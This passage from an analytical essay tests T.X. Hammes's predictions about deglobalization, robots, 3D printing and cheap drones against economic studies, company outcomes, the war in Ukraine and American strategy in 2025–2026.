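More imports do not by themselves contradict Hammes, since deglobalization is a fall in trade *relative to output*. The bicycle maker's imports, for example, grew by 20 percent while its output of bicycles grew by 50 percent. Dijkstra and Wacker (2025), in *Robots, shoring patterns, and employment*, come closer to testing whether robots cause such a fall, using data on 15 manufacturing industries in 35 countries over the decade before 2018. In industries that added robots, output, employment, domestic inputs and foreign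 inputs all grew by about the same proportion. The domestic share of inputs therefore did not change significantly, which suggests that robots moved production neither home nor abroad.

But Dijkstra and Wacker report only associations, and a surge in demand could lead an industry to buy both robots and parts. *Robot Imports and Firm-Level Outcomes*, a study of French companies from 1994 to 2013, similarly found that companies facing higher demand both bought robots and hired people, so robots appeared to increase employment. Once the researchers isolated the effect of automation, they found that automation reduced employment.

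Trade policy can also drive both automation and reshoring. In *Will Trade Uncertainty Boost Automation?*, Firooz, Leduc and colleagues (2025) studied American industries from 2004 to 2022. When trade policy became less predictable, industries that relied on foreign parts cut imports of those parts and added robots more than other industries did. Some of the estimates are imprecise, and they show differences between industries, not changes in the whole economy. Still, they support the explanation that companies bring work home because trade has become risky and then automate to keep the cost down. In that account, fewer companies could afford to return without robots.

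These studies suggest that robots have taken some work from Mexico but have not reduced rich countries' trade with poorer ones in general. The United States may differ because its companies had already moved so much assembly to Mexico, and the Spanish results suggest that robots displace foreign work mainly at firms that had already gone abroad. Most of the data end before 2019 and cover conventional industrial robots. Hammes based his forecast on cheaper, more adaptable machines, which could have a larger effect.

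### Hearing aids and other printed products

Hearing aids are the best test of 3D printing because nearly the whole industry adopted it at once. Freund, Mulabdic and Ruta report in *Is 3D Printing a Threat to Global Trade?* (2019) that manufacturers switched in fewer than 500 days in the mid-2000s, reducing nine production steps to three: scanning the ear, modelling the shell and printing it. Each shell fits one person's ear, so hearing aids are also an example of mass customization, which Hammes thought only local factories could provide.

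Freund and colleagues estimated that 3D printing raised trade in hearing aids by 58 percent over nearly a decade. They compared hearing-aid exports before and after 2007 with exports of similar high-tech goods, such as optical and medical instruments, assuming that all would otherwise have grown at the same rate. A second method compared each country's hearing-aid exports with a weighted mix of its other high-tech exports. It gave an estimate of 56 percent, though random variation could produce a gap that large about one time in eight.

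The likely explanation is the same as for robots. The average price of hearing aids entering the United States fell by about a quarter after 2007. Among Americans over 70 with hearing loss, the share using an aid rose from 26 to 32 percent between 2008 and 2013. Denmark, Switzerland and Singapore remained the main exporters, while China, Mexico and Vietnam increased their share. A printer costs only about $150,000, but making hearing aids in volume also requires scanners, software and skilled technicians, which favours places that already have them.

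Hearing aids are unusually well suited to trade because they weigh very little and sell in the United States for more than $2,300 each, so shipping adds almost nothing to the price. Printing makes only the shell, not the electronics inside. The comparison with other goods cannot separate the effect of printing from the effects of anything else that changed only for hearing aids after 2007, such as better electronics or ageing customers.

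Freund and colleagues therefore looked at 35 other product groups that include some printable goods, and found that trade in them grew by about 6 percent more than trade in other goods. The gain was largest for light products such as spectacles and vanished for heavy ones such as aircraft parts. Imports of the heaviest products, mainly machinery, fell. This fits Hammes's argument, because local production saves the most on goods that are expensive to ship. The evidence is weak, since the groups also include unprintable goods and Freund and colleagues assume that printing reached all the groups in 2007. Still, Hammes's forecast is more plausible for machine parts than for medical devices.

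UC San Diego's *Despite Fears, 3D Printing Has Positive Effects on Global Trade*, which describes the published version of the study, adds that the growth in trade could be short-lived if local producers or consumers get easier access to printers.

### What happened to the companies

The plant with a hundred printers that impressed Hammes belonged to the start-up CloudDDM, later Fast Radius. CloudDDM's *Industrial Scale 3D Printing Operation on UPS Supply Chain Solutions Campus* (2015) announced the plant's opening next to the UPS air hub in Louisville, Kentucky. According to FreightWaves' *3D printing on UPS’s doorstep*, the plant started with four kinds of plastic, with plans to add metal. Darrow (2016) reported that UPS and the software company SAP announced a wider network a year later, which would deliver some printed parts within a day.

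Fast Radius agreed in 2021 to go public by merging with a publicly listed shell company. 3D Printing Industry reports that the deal was meant to raise $445 million and that Fast Radius aimed for $635 million in revenue by 2025. The listing raised only about $70 million, and the company filed for bankruptcy in November 2022, blaming turbulent capital markets. The manufacturing group SyBridge bought some of its assets for about $15.9 million, according to 3D Printing Journal's *SyBridge Technologies acquired “certain assets” from the bankrupt Fast Radius*.

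The bankruptcy is better evidence about the company's finances than about 3D printing. The plant's location matters more for Hammes's argument, because Fast Radius put its printers beside an air hub so that it could ship parts all over the world. Such a plant saves customers from keeping spare parts in stock, but it still depends on long-distance freight.

Carbon, whose printer Hammes described as a hundred times faster than earlier ones, stayed in business and found customers in dentistry and sports equipment. SyBridge said in 2025 that it had printed almost 2 million parts on Carbon machines in eight years, or about 250,000 a year. That is far below the local production runs of "five million or ten million" that Hammes quoted a BCG analyst as expecting, though SyBridge is only one customer and the analyst was describing automated plants in general. A printer can be much faster than earlier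 models and still be slower than a mould that makes a part every few seconds.

Adidas came closest to trying what Hammes described. It opened automated "Speedfactories" in Ansbach, Germany, and near Atlanta to make running shoes close to their buyers. Faber, drawing on a 2017 article in *The Economist*, cited them as an example of reshoring and reported that they made 500,000 pairs a year with about 160 workers, while a typical factory in Asia employed more than 1,000. But Adidas sold over 400 million pairs a year, so they made only about one pair in 800.

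In November 2019, a month after Hammes's book came out, Adidas announced that it would close both factories by April 2020 and move their technology to two suppliers in Asia. It said this would make better use of production capacity and allow more variety in design. The Speedfactories could make only a narrow range of shoes, while the Asian suppliers already had the materials, skilled workers and component makers for many kinds of shoe. Labour had become a small part of the cost in Germany, but Asia kept its other advantages, and Adidas could move the robots there too.

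Indoor farms fared worse. AeroFarms, a large American grower of salad leaves, filed for bankruptcy in June 2023, though it later resumed business. Bowery Farming, which investors had valued at $2.3 billion in 2021, closed in November 2024, and Plenty filed for bankruptcy in March 2025. These farms had to pay for buildings, labour and electric light to grow a cheap vegetable, and borrowing became expensive after 2022. Hammes wrote that indoor farms use 40 percent less power. This is probably a comparison between newer and older lamps, since crops in a field don't need lamps.

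Even successful indoor farms might not have reduced American imports much, because most American lettuce comes from California and Arizona. Meanwhile, the imported share of the country's fresh vegetables rose from about 20 percent in 2007 to 38 percent in 2021, according to the US Department of Agriculture. For fresh fruit it rose from about 50 to 60 percent.

A handful of cases cannot show that local automated production is unprofitable in general. Start-ups often fail, and rising interest rates hurt many in other industries too. But Hammes picked the printing and farming examples because they looked promising, so their record is somewhat stronger evidence than that of companies chosen at random. Adidas is the most informative case because it had plenty of money and kept using the technology after moving production out of Germany and the United States.

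### Call centres and jobs

In 2016 Hammes wrote that call centres were moving from low-wage areas "to server banks", but in 2018 he wrote that they were moving "back to the United States". He expected software to replace some of the jobs and Americans to take over others.

So far there is more sign of call-centre jobs disappearing than of them coming home. Revelio Labs, a workforce data firm, reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) that global call-centre employment was 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries, where employment should have grown if the work were coming home. It coincided with the spread of AI chatbots, though the timing alone does not prove that they caused it. In the middle-income countries that Revelio studied, half of the call-centre workers who changed jobs went into other customer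 service, sales or office work, usually for less pay.

Firms in the Philippines, one of the two countries Hammes expected to lose this work, have continued to hire. The Straits Times, in *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?* (November 2026), cites the industry association's figure of about 60,000 workers added in 2025. The figure covers call centres and firms that do other office work, so call-centre employment could be shrinking even though office work as a whole has not left the country.

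The forecasts Hammes cited ranged from 16 to 47 percent of jobs lost. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen of Stanford found nothing on that scale in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026). They did find that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. That gap is large, but it concerns one age group in some occupations.

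A Statistics Canada study found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to Head Topics (*StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*, November 2026). Hiring of young people also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that a weak labour market explains part of the decline. These results show that losses by 2026 were far smaller than the headline percentages might suggest, but they do not refute PwC's forecast of 38 percent, which runs to about 2032.

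None of these employment studies tracks whether work crossed a border. If an American bank replaces a call centre in Manila with American software, the United States imports fewer services but gains hardly any jobs. If an Australian bank does the same, Australia imports from the United States instead of the Philippines, and trade falls only if the software costs less than the call centre did. Factory work raises a similar problem for Hammes's political argument. Krenz and colleagues found that reshoring went with higher pay and employment for highly skilled workers but not for low-skilled workers, so production can return without restoring the jobs that voters associate with it.

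## The security argument, its reviewers and events since 2019

American strategists have long treated stability abroad as an economic interest. According to World Politics Review's *The New Isolationism*, a response to Hammes's essay of August 2016, they reasoned that a distant war could interrupt trade or cut off resources, so the United States built armed forces that could fight far from home. Hammes thinks this reasoning will lose its force if Americans make most of what they buy. Hammes wrote in the 2016 essay that keeping order abroad would then "be seen purely as a cost".

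In the book, Hammes gives four reasons to expect less public support for interventions. He expects new technology to disrupt employment, the country to rely less on overseas trade, interventions to cost more, and a tight budget to force a choice between domestic programmes and defence. Sarah Tenney quotes the passage in her July 2020 review for The Strategy Bridge. In the publisher's description, the most important reason is that interventions will take more lives and more money.

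Of Hammes's reasons for expecting the United States to pull back, only the one about trade requires deglobalization. Robots could destroy jobs while trade grew, cheap weapons could make wars costlier in any economy, and an ageing population strains the budget regardless. Hammes could therefore be right about an American withdrawal even if trade doesn't shrink, so a withdrawal would be weak evidence for his economic theory.

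Hammes's own evidence about public opinion points mostly to causes other than automation. In 2018 he cited a 2016 Pew Research Center poll in which 57 percent of Americans wanted their country to deal with its own problems and let other countries manage as best they could. He linked this mood to costly failures from Vietnam to Syria and to anger at allies who spent too little on defence. Automation can hardly have produced this mood, since he thought in 2016 that the shift had barely begun.

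His 2016 essay also describes what a retreat might look like. Voters might insist on "defending the hemisphere and assuring access to the global commons". These commons are the sea lanes, airspace, outer space and computer networks that all countries use. The armed forces would punish bad behaviour instead of staying to stabilize a region, an approach Hammes called gunboat diplomacy. Europeans would have to decide whether Russia or mass migration was the greater threat, and some Asian countries might build nuclear weapons.

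### Why cheap weapons should favour the defender

An attacking army has to move, which makes it visible, while a defender can wait in a bunker or an ordinary building and give off no signal until it fires. Hammes compared the coming battlefield to the period from 1863 to 1917, when anyone above ground within range was easy to kill and armies dug trenches. Guided drones, missiles and mines could recreate those conditions over much greater distances if countries can afford them by the thousand.

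Hammes applied the same reasoning to ships and aircraft. An enemy can put an aircraft carrier out of action without sinking it, by damaging its radar or the planes on its deck. Fighter planes are most vulnerable on the ground, at bases with known locations. Drones and cruise missiles can fly farther than fighters, so they can force the fighters back to bases too far from their targets. In general, he expected that stopping others from using the land, sea or air would become easier than using it oneself.

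The war in Ukraine supports much of Hammes's security argument. The front moved slowly from the end of 2022 to the end of 2025, although both sides lost enormous numbers of men. Ukraine had no large warships left, yet its missiles and unmanned boats sank several Russian ships and drove most of the Black Sea Fleet away from Crimea. Hammes had also warned in 2018 that small drones would attack aircraft at their home bases. In June 2025 Ukraine attacked bombers parked at Russian bases with 117 drones that its agents had smuggled into the country in trucks. Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated that it had hit about 20 and destroyed half of those.

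Drones were only one cause of the stalemate on land. Minefields, trenches and artillery did much to stop Ukraine's offensive in 2023, when Ukraine had far fewer drones than it did later. Neither side could use its air force freely over the front. An attacker can also have the better drones. Azerbaijan used them to destroy Armenian armour and air defences in 2020 and won back territory in six weeks.

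Jensen (2026), in *The Art of Swarming*, accepts that cheap sensors and long-range weapons have made it deadly to mass forces. But he argues that drone swarms can restore the offensive if commanders have a clear plan for using them, and he works through cases in Kaliningrad, the Baltics and the South China Sea. These are proposals for future operations, so they do not outweigh the record in Ukraine. They still raise a fair objection to Hammes, because drones that can find dug-in defenders would remove the advantage he attributes to defence. Mark Peters, a retired US Air Force officer, noticed a similar problem in Hammes's book. Hammes predicts both a dominant defence and a loss of immunity from attack, which Peters thought could make defence "both preeminent and irrelevant".

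The contradiction is smaller if "defence" means stopping an army or fleet from advancing. When the defender is protecting a city or a power station, cheap weapons help the attacker. A Patriot interceptor costs about $4 million, and the long-range drones that Russia sends against Ukrainian cities cost perhaps $35,000 each, so shooting down drones with Patriots would cost more than a hundred times as much as launching them. Defenders therefore use guns, jamming and cheaper interceptors where they can. The White House's *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2025) describes a "huge gap" between the cost of such weapons and that of defending against them.

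The Houthis, who control much of Yemen, showed that a group without a recognised state could use these weapons against world trade. They began attacking ships in the Red Sea in November 2023, and the number of ships using the Suez Canal halved in 2024. In 2018 Hammes had predicted that damage to a few ships would raise insurance rates and frighten owners away from contested waters. Trade continued because most of the ships went around Africa. The United States bombed the Houthis for seven weeks in 2025, then stopped in exchange for a promise to leave American ships alone.

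Carriers and manned aircraft have lasted better than Hammes's warnings suggest. The Houthis repeatedly fired at American warships but did not hit a carrier, though a stronger enemy such as China might. In June 2025 American B-2 bombers flew from Missouri to attack Iran's nuclear sites and returned without loss. Hammes had allowed for this, writing that only bombers could still outrange drones. Iran retaliated with missiles against an American air base in Qatar after the Americans had moved most of their aircraft away, which fits his view of forward bases.

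### Mobilization and the estimate of 10,000 drones a day

Manufacturing matters to this argument because cheap weapons give an advantage only in large numbers. Hammes noted that wars between major powers usually last for years and that a country has to replace what it loses. In the Second World War, American car factories could switch to making tanks and aircraft. By 1990 weapons had become too complicated for that, and the United States had stopped planning for industrial mobilization. Hammes thought 3D printing would make mobilization possible again because printers can switch products easily. The government would still have to prepare the parts that civilian firms don't make, such as warheads and target-recognition software.

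To show the possible scale of drone production, Hammes used a drone that researchers at the University of Virginia had printed and assembled for $800. Its body took about a day to print. If a new printer worked a hundred times faster, it could make 100 bodies a day, and a plant with 100 of these printers could make 10,000.

Each printer would have to finish a body every 14 minutes, day and night, with no failures. The plant would make 3.65 million bodies a year, nearly fifteen times as many parts as SyBridge has averaged on its Carbon printers. Most of the $800 went on an Android phone that navigated the drone, so the plant would also need 10,000 phones a day. Factories in Asia make nearly all the world's phones. Printing might save weeks of preparing moulds and tools, but it wouldn't shorten the wait for the electronics.

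However, 10,000 a day was a close forecast of what a country at war could make. Ukraine's government reported output of about 2.2 million drones in 2024 (roughly 6,000 a day) and planned to buy 4.5 million small attack drones in 2025 (about 12,000 a day). Hundreds of firms and workshops made them, mostly by assembling bought components, with some use of 3D printing. Hammes also thought that drones would have to fly themselves because no army could find enough pilots. Ukraine instead trained pilots in large numbers, so mass use came before autonomy. Kasapoğlu (2026), in *The Rise Of Machine-Speed Adaptive Hyperwar In Ukraine's Drone Campaign*, describes a more recent move towards battle networks that use AI.

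Ukraine's defence ministry said domestic firms supplied about 96 percent of the small attack drones it bought in 2024, but those firms relied heavily on China for motors, batteries, cameras and circuit boards. In March 2025 the Ukrainian company Vyriy made news by delivering 1,000 drones built entirely from Ukrainian components, though even those components contained foreign materials such as magnets and chips. China has also tightened its export controls on drone parts, which shows how much a supplier can influence another country's war.

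Batteries are a particular weakness, since China makes most of them. In *Establishing Battery Supply Chain Resilience for Drones*, Bazilian, Gilbert and Mistry (2026) point out that armed forces have treated fuel and ammunition as limits on endurance for more than a century but have only begun to pay attention to batteries. The United States could hardly count on Chinese parts in a war with China. Cheap weapons have therefore given governments a reason to bring production home, but that reason is fear of losing the supply rather than lower costs. If domestic parts were already cheaper, as Hammes's economic theory implies, Ukrainian firms would not have needed a war to start making them.

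### The reviews

Tenney, a political scientist at The Citadel, a military college in South Carolina, found both halves of the book clear and convincing but thought they didn't fit together. In the first half, Hammes predicts mass unemployment and growing inequality, which she would expect to lead to unrest, civil war and terrorism, above all in countries with many young people and sharp ethnic or religious divisions. The second half is about war between great powers. She wanted more on conflicts within states, and asked whether insurgents with cheap weapons would strengthen the case against intervening.

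This is a good objection to the book's logic, but it cannot be tested yet because job losses have not reached the scale Hammes expected. The Houthis' success suggests she was right to ask for more on armed groups. Hammes did see part of the problem. He warned in his 2018 chapter that the new technologies could make insurgents much more dangerous, and that China's leaders might restrict the technologies for that reason.

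Tenney also asked how Russia and Iran could remain serious threats if the world oil market collapsed, as the first half of the book implies. Hammes had answered this for Russia in 2018. He expected cheap oil, a shrinking population and a lack of foreign investment to weaken Russia as a conventional threat in the long run, but he thought it could still seize some eastern European countries before NATO forces arrived. This answer is consistent, but it relied on his forecast of cheap oil. Oil was expensive when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and by 2024 Russia was spending around 7 percent of its GDP on its armed forces.

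Peters likewise complained that the book's parts were poorly integrated, but he was more enthusiastic overall. He thought the early chapters on technology were the best and called the book a must-read for anyone working in international security. He found the military chapters slightly weaker and gave their treatment of nanotechnology as an example. The book covers explosives, new carbon materials and radiation-resistant circuits in under two pages. It later gives nanotechnology as a reason drones will excel, but doesn't refer back to any of them.

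Both reviewers looked for a connection between the decline in trade and the spread of cheap weapons, but there may not be one. Hammes attributes both to the same technologies, and neither causes the other. A world with growing trade could have just as many drones, and Ukraine's drone industry depends on trade. The two halves of the book are connected only when voters decide whether intervening is worthwhile and when a factory has to replace weapons lost in battle.

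Tenney's own view that great-power war has become "all but obsolete" since 1945 has held up in a narrow sense. Russia's invasion of Ukraine is the largest war in Europe since 1945, but neither Ukraine nor Iran is a great power. In 2025 the National Defense University judged a direct and destructive clash between the United States, China and Russia relatively unlikely for the rest of the decade.

A long peace between great powers is weaker evidence against a future war than it seems. If the chance of a great-power war were 1 percent a year, eighty years would still pass without one about 45 percent of the time (0.99⁸⁰ ≈ 0.45). American and Chinese troops also fought each other in Korea from 1950 to 1953, though China was then much weaker. Tenney wondered whether wars over territory would fade as countries competed for markets and talent instead, but Russia has since fought a long war for territory.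 The book's attention to wars between states now looks more justified than it did in 2020.

She saw little in deglobalization to suggest that great-power war would return. Many economists and political scientists would disagree, arguing that countries with less trade to lose have less reason to keep the peace. The war in Ukraine is a poor example of this. Russia supplied more than half of Germany's imported gas in 2021 and invaded anyway, and the war then caused the trade to collapse.

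### American strategy and alliances

Hammes's 2016 forecast resembles the strategy the Trump administration published in late 2025. Hammes had predicted that Americans would lose interest in "propping up global stability", and the White House declared an end to the days of "propping up the entire world order like Atlas". The administration put the Western Hemisphere first, promised to keep outside powers from controlling important assets there, and listed open sea lanes as a vital interest. In January 2026 American forces raided Caracas and captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, which is close to what Hammes meant by gunboat diplomacy.

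The Pentagon followed with its own strategy that month. Breaking Defense (2026) lists the strategy's priorities, in order, as defending the homeland, deterring China, sharing more of the burden with allies and expanding the defence industry. Allies outside the Americas and the Indo-Pacific are to take primary responsibility for their own defence with "more limited support from American forces", according to a passage quoted by the German broadcaster DW. OSW, a research institute in Warsaw, notes in *US National Defense Strategy* (2026) that this transfer of responsibility is meant to be rapid and applies particularly to Europe.

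The administration's stated reasons differ from Hammes's. He expected production to return to the United States first and American interest in the world to fade as a result. The White House treats reindustrialization as a future goal, to be pursued through tariffs and new technologies. It complains that free trade "hollowed out" the middle class and that allies passed the cost of their defence on to Americans. On this account, resentment of globalization led to both the tariffs and the retreat. This is close to Hammes's point about disrupted employment, though he blamed machines more than imports.

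Outside analysts mostly point to other motives for the focus on the Americas. Chatham House's *The 'Trump Corollary' in the US security strategy brings a new focus* (2025) identifies two aims, preventing migration and imposing American domination. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Is the Future of American Strategy in the Western Hemisphere?* says Washington has based its policy in the region mainly on migration, drugs and crime. CSIS's *Experts React* gives trade a larger part, connecting the shift in strategy with the April 2025 tariffs and disputes over burden-sharing. But tariffs are a government choice, and Hammes argued that technology would cut trade whatever governments did.

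The timing also counts against deglobalization as the cause. American goods imports were about the same share of GDP in 2024 as in 2019, yet policy changed sharply with the presidency. Congress approved about $175 billion in Ukraine-related aid between 2022 and 2024 under Joe Biden, and Donald Trump then left Europe to pay most of the cost of further weapons. The National Defense University now assumes that American foreign policy can change with each administration. It also reports that the public became more wary of the burdens of leadership during Biden's term, so the trend is not due to one president alone.

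In Asia, the administration has kept the commitments that Hammes feared voters would abandon, and it justifies them partly by trade. The White House calls deterring a war over Taiwan a priority, citing the island's dominance in semiconductors and the third of world shipping that crosses the South China Sea. It plans to block aggression anywhere along the first island chain, which runs from Japan through Taiwan to the Philippines. In 2018, Hammes recommended defending the same chain with land-based missiles and drones.

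In 2018 Hammes thought it very likely that all nations would face significant decreases in military spending. Budget pressure has since increased, but it has not had the effect he predicted. Interest on the US federal debt overtook American defence spending in 2024, but the defence budget kept growing. World military spending rose by 37 percent in real terms between 2015 and 2024, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. In 2025 NATO members agreed to a target of 5 percent of GDP, including spending on related infrastructure. Hammes wanted allies to carry more of the burden, and they are doing so because of Russia and pressure from the United States.

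### The war on Iran

The clearest use of Hammes's reasoning in the 2025 strategy concerns the Middle East. The White House wrote that America's historic reason for focusing on the region would recede because the United States had become a net energy exporter and was producing more energy. It also wrote that the days when the Middle East dominated American foreign policy were "thankfully over". On 28 February 2026, less than three months after the strategy came out, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran.

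Energy independence protects a country less than this reasoning implies. The same strategy lists an open Strait of Hormuz, the passage for Gulf oil, as a core American interest. Oil has a world price, so trouble in the Gulf raises fuel costs in Ohio even if every barrel burned there comes from Texas. The United States uses about 20 million barrels a day, so a $10 rise in the price of a barrel costs its consumers about $200 million a day. American oil companies gain roughly as much, which offsets the loss for the country as a whole, but drivers still pay more. Voters can therefore have a strong interest in the Gulf even if the United States imports nothing from it.

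Whether the war contradicts Hammes depends on which of his forecasts one uses. He forecast that the American public and government would lose the will to fight overseas, which is hard to reconcile with the war. But he also expected the United States to keep punishing its enemies and stop trying to rebuild their countries, and the White House had ruled out more "nation-building" wars. A forecast that allows for both staying out and attacking is difficult to refute. The length of the war provides a partial test, because gunboat diplomacy implies a short operation. In October 2026, more than seven months after the first strikes, CSIS held a public event called "The Iran War: How Does This End?"

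Deglobalization explains little about why the war started. Iran's nuclear programme and Israel's security, both decades-old concerns, had also brought the United States into conflict with Iran in June 2025. Cheap weapons are more relevant to how such a war goes. Iran had invested for years in drones and missiles to make up for its weak air force, but the damage they threatened was not enough to deter the United States from going to war.
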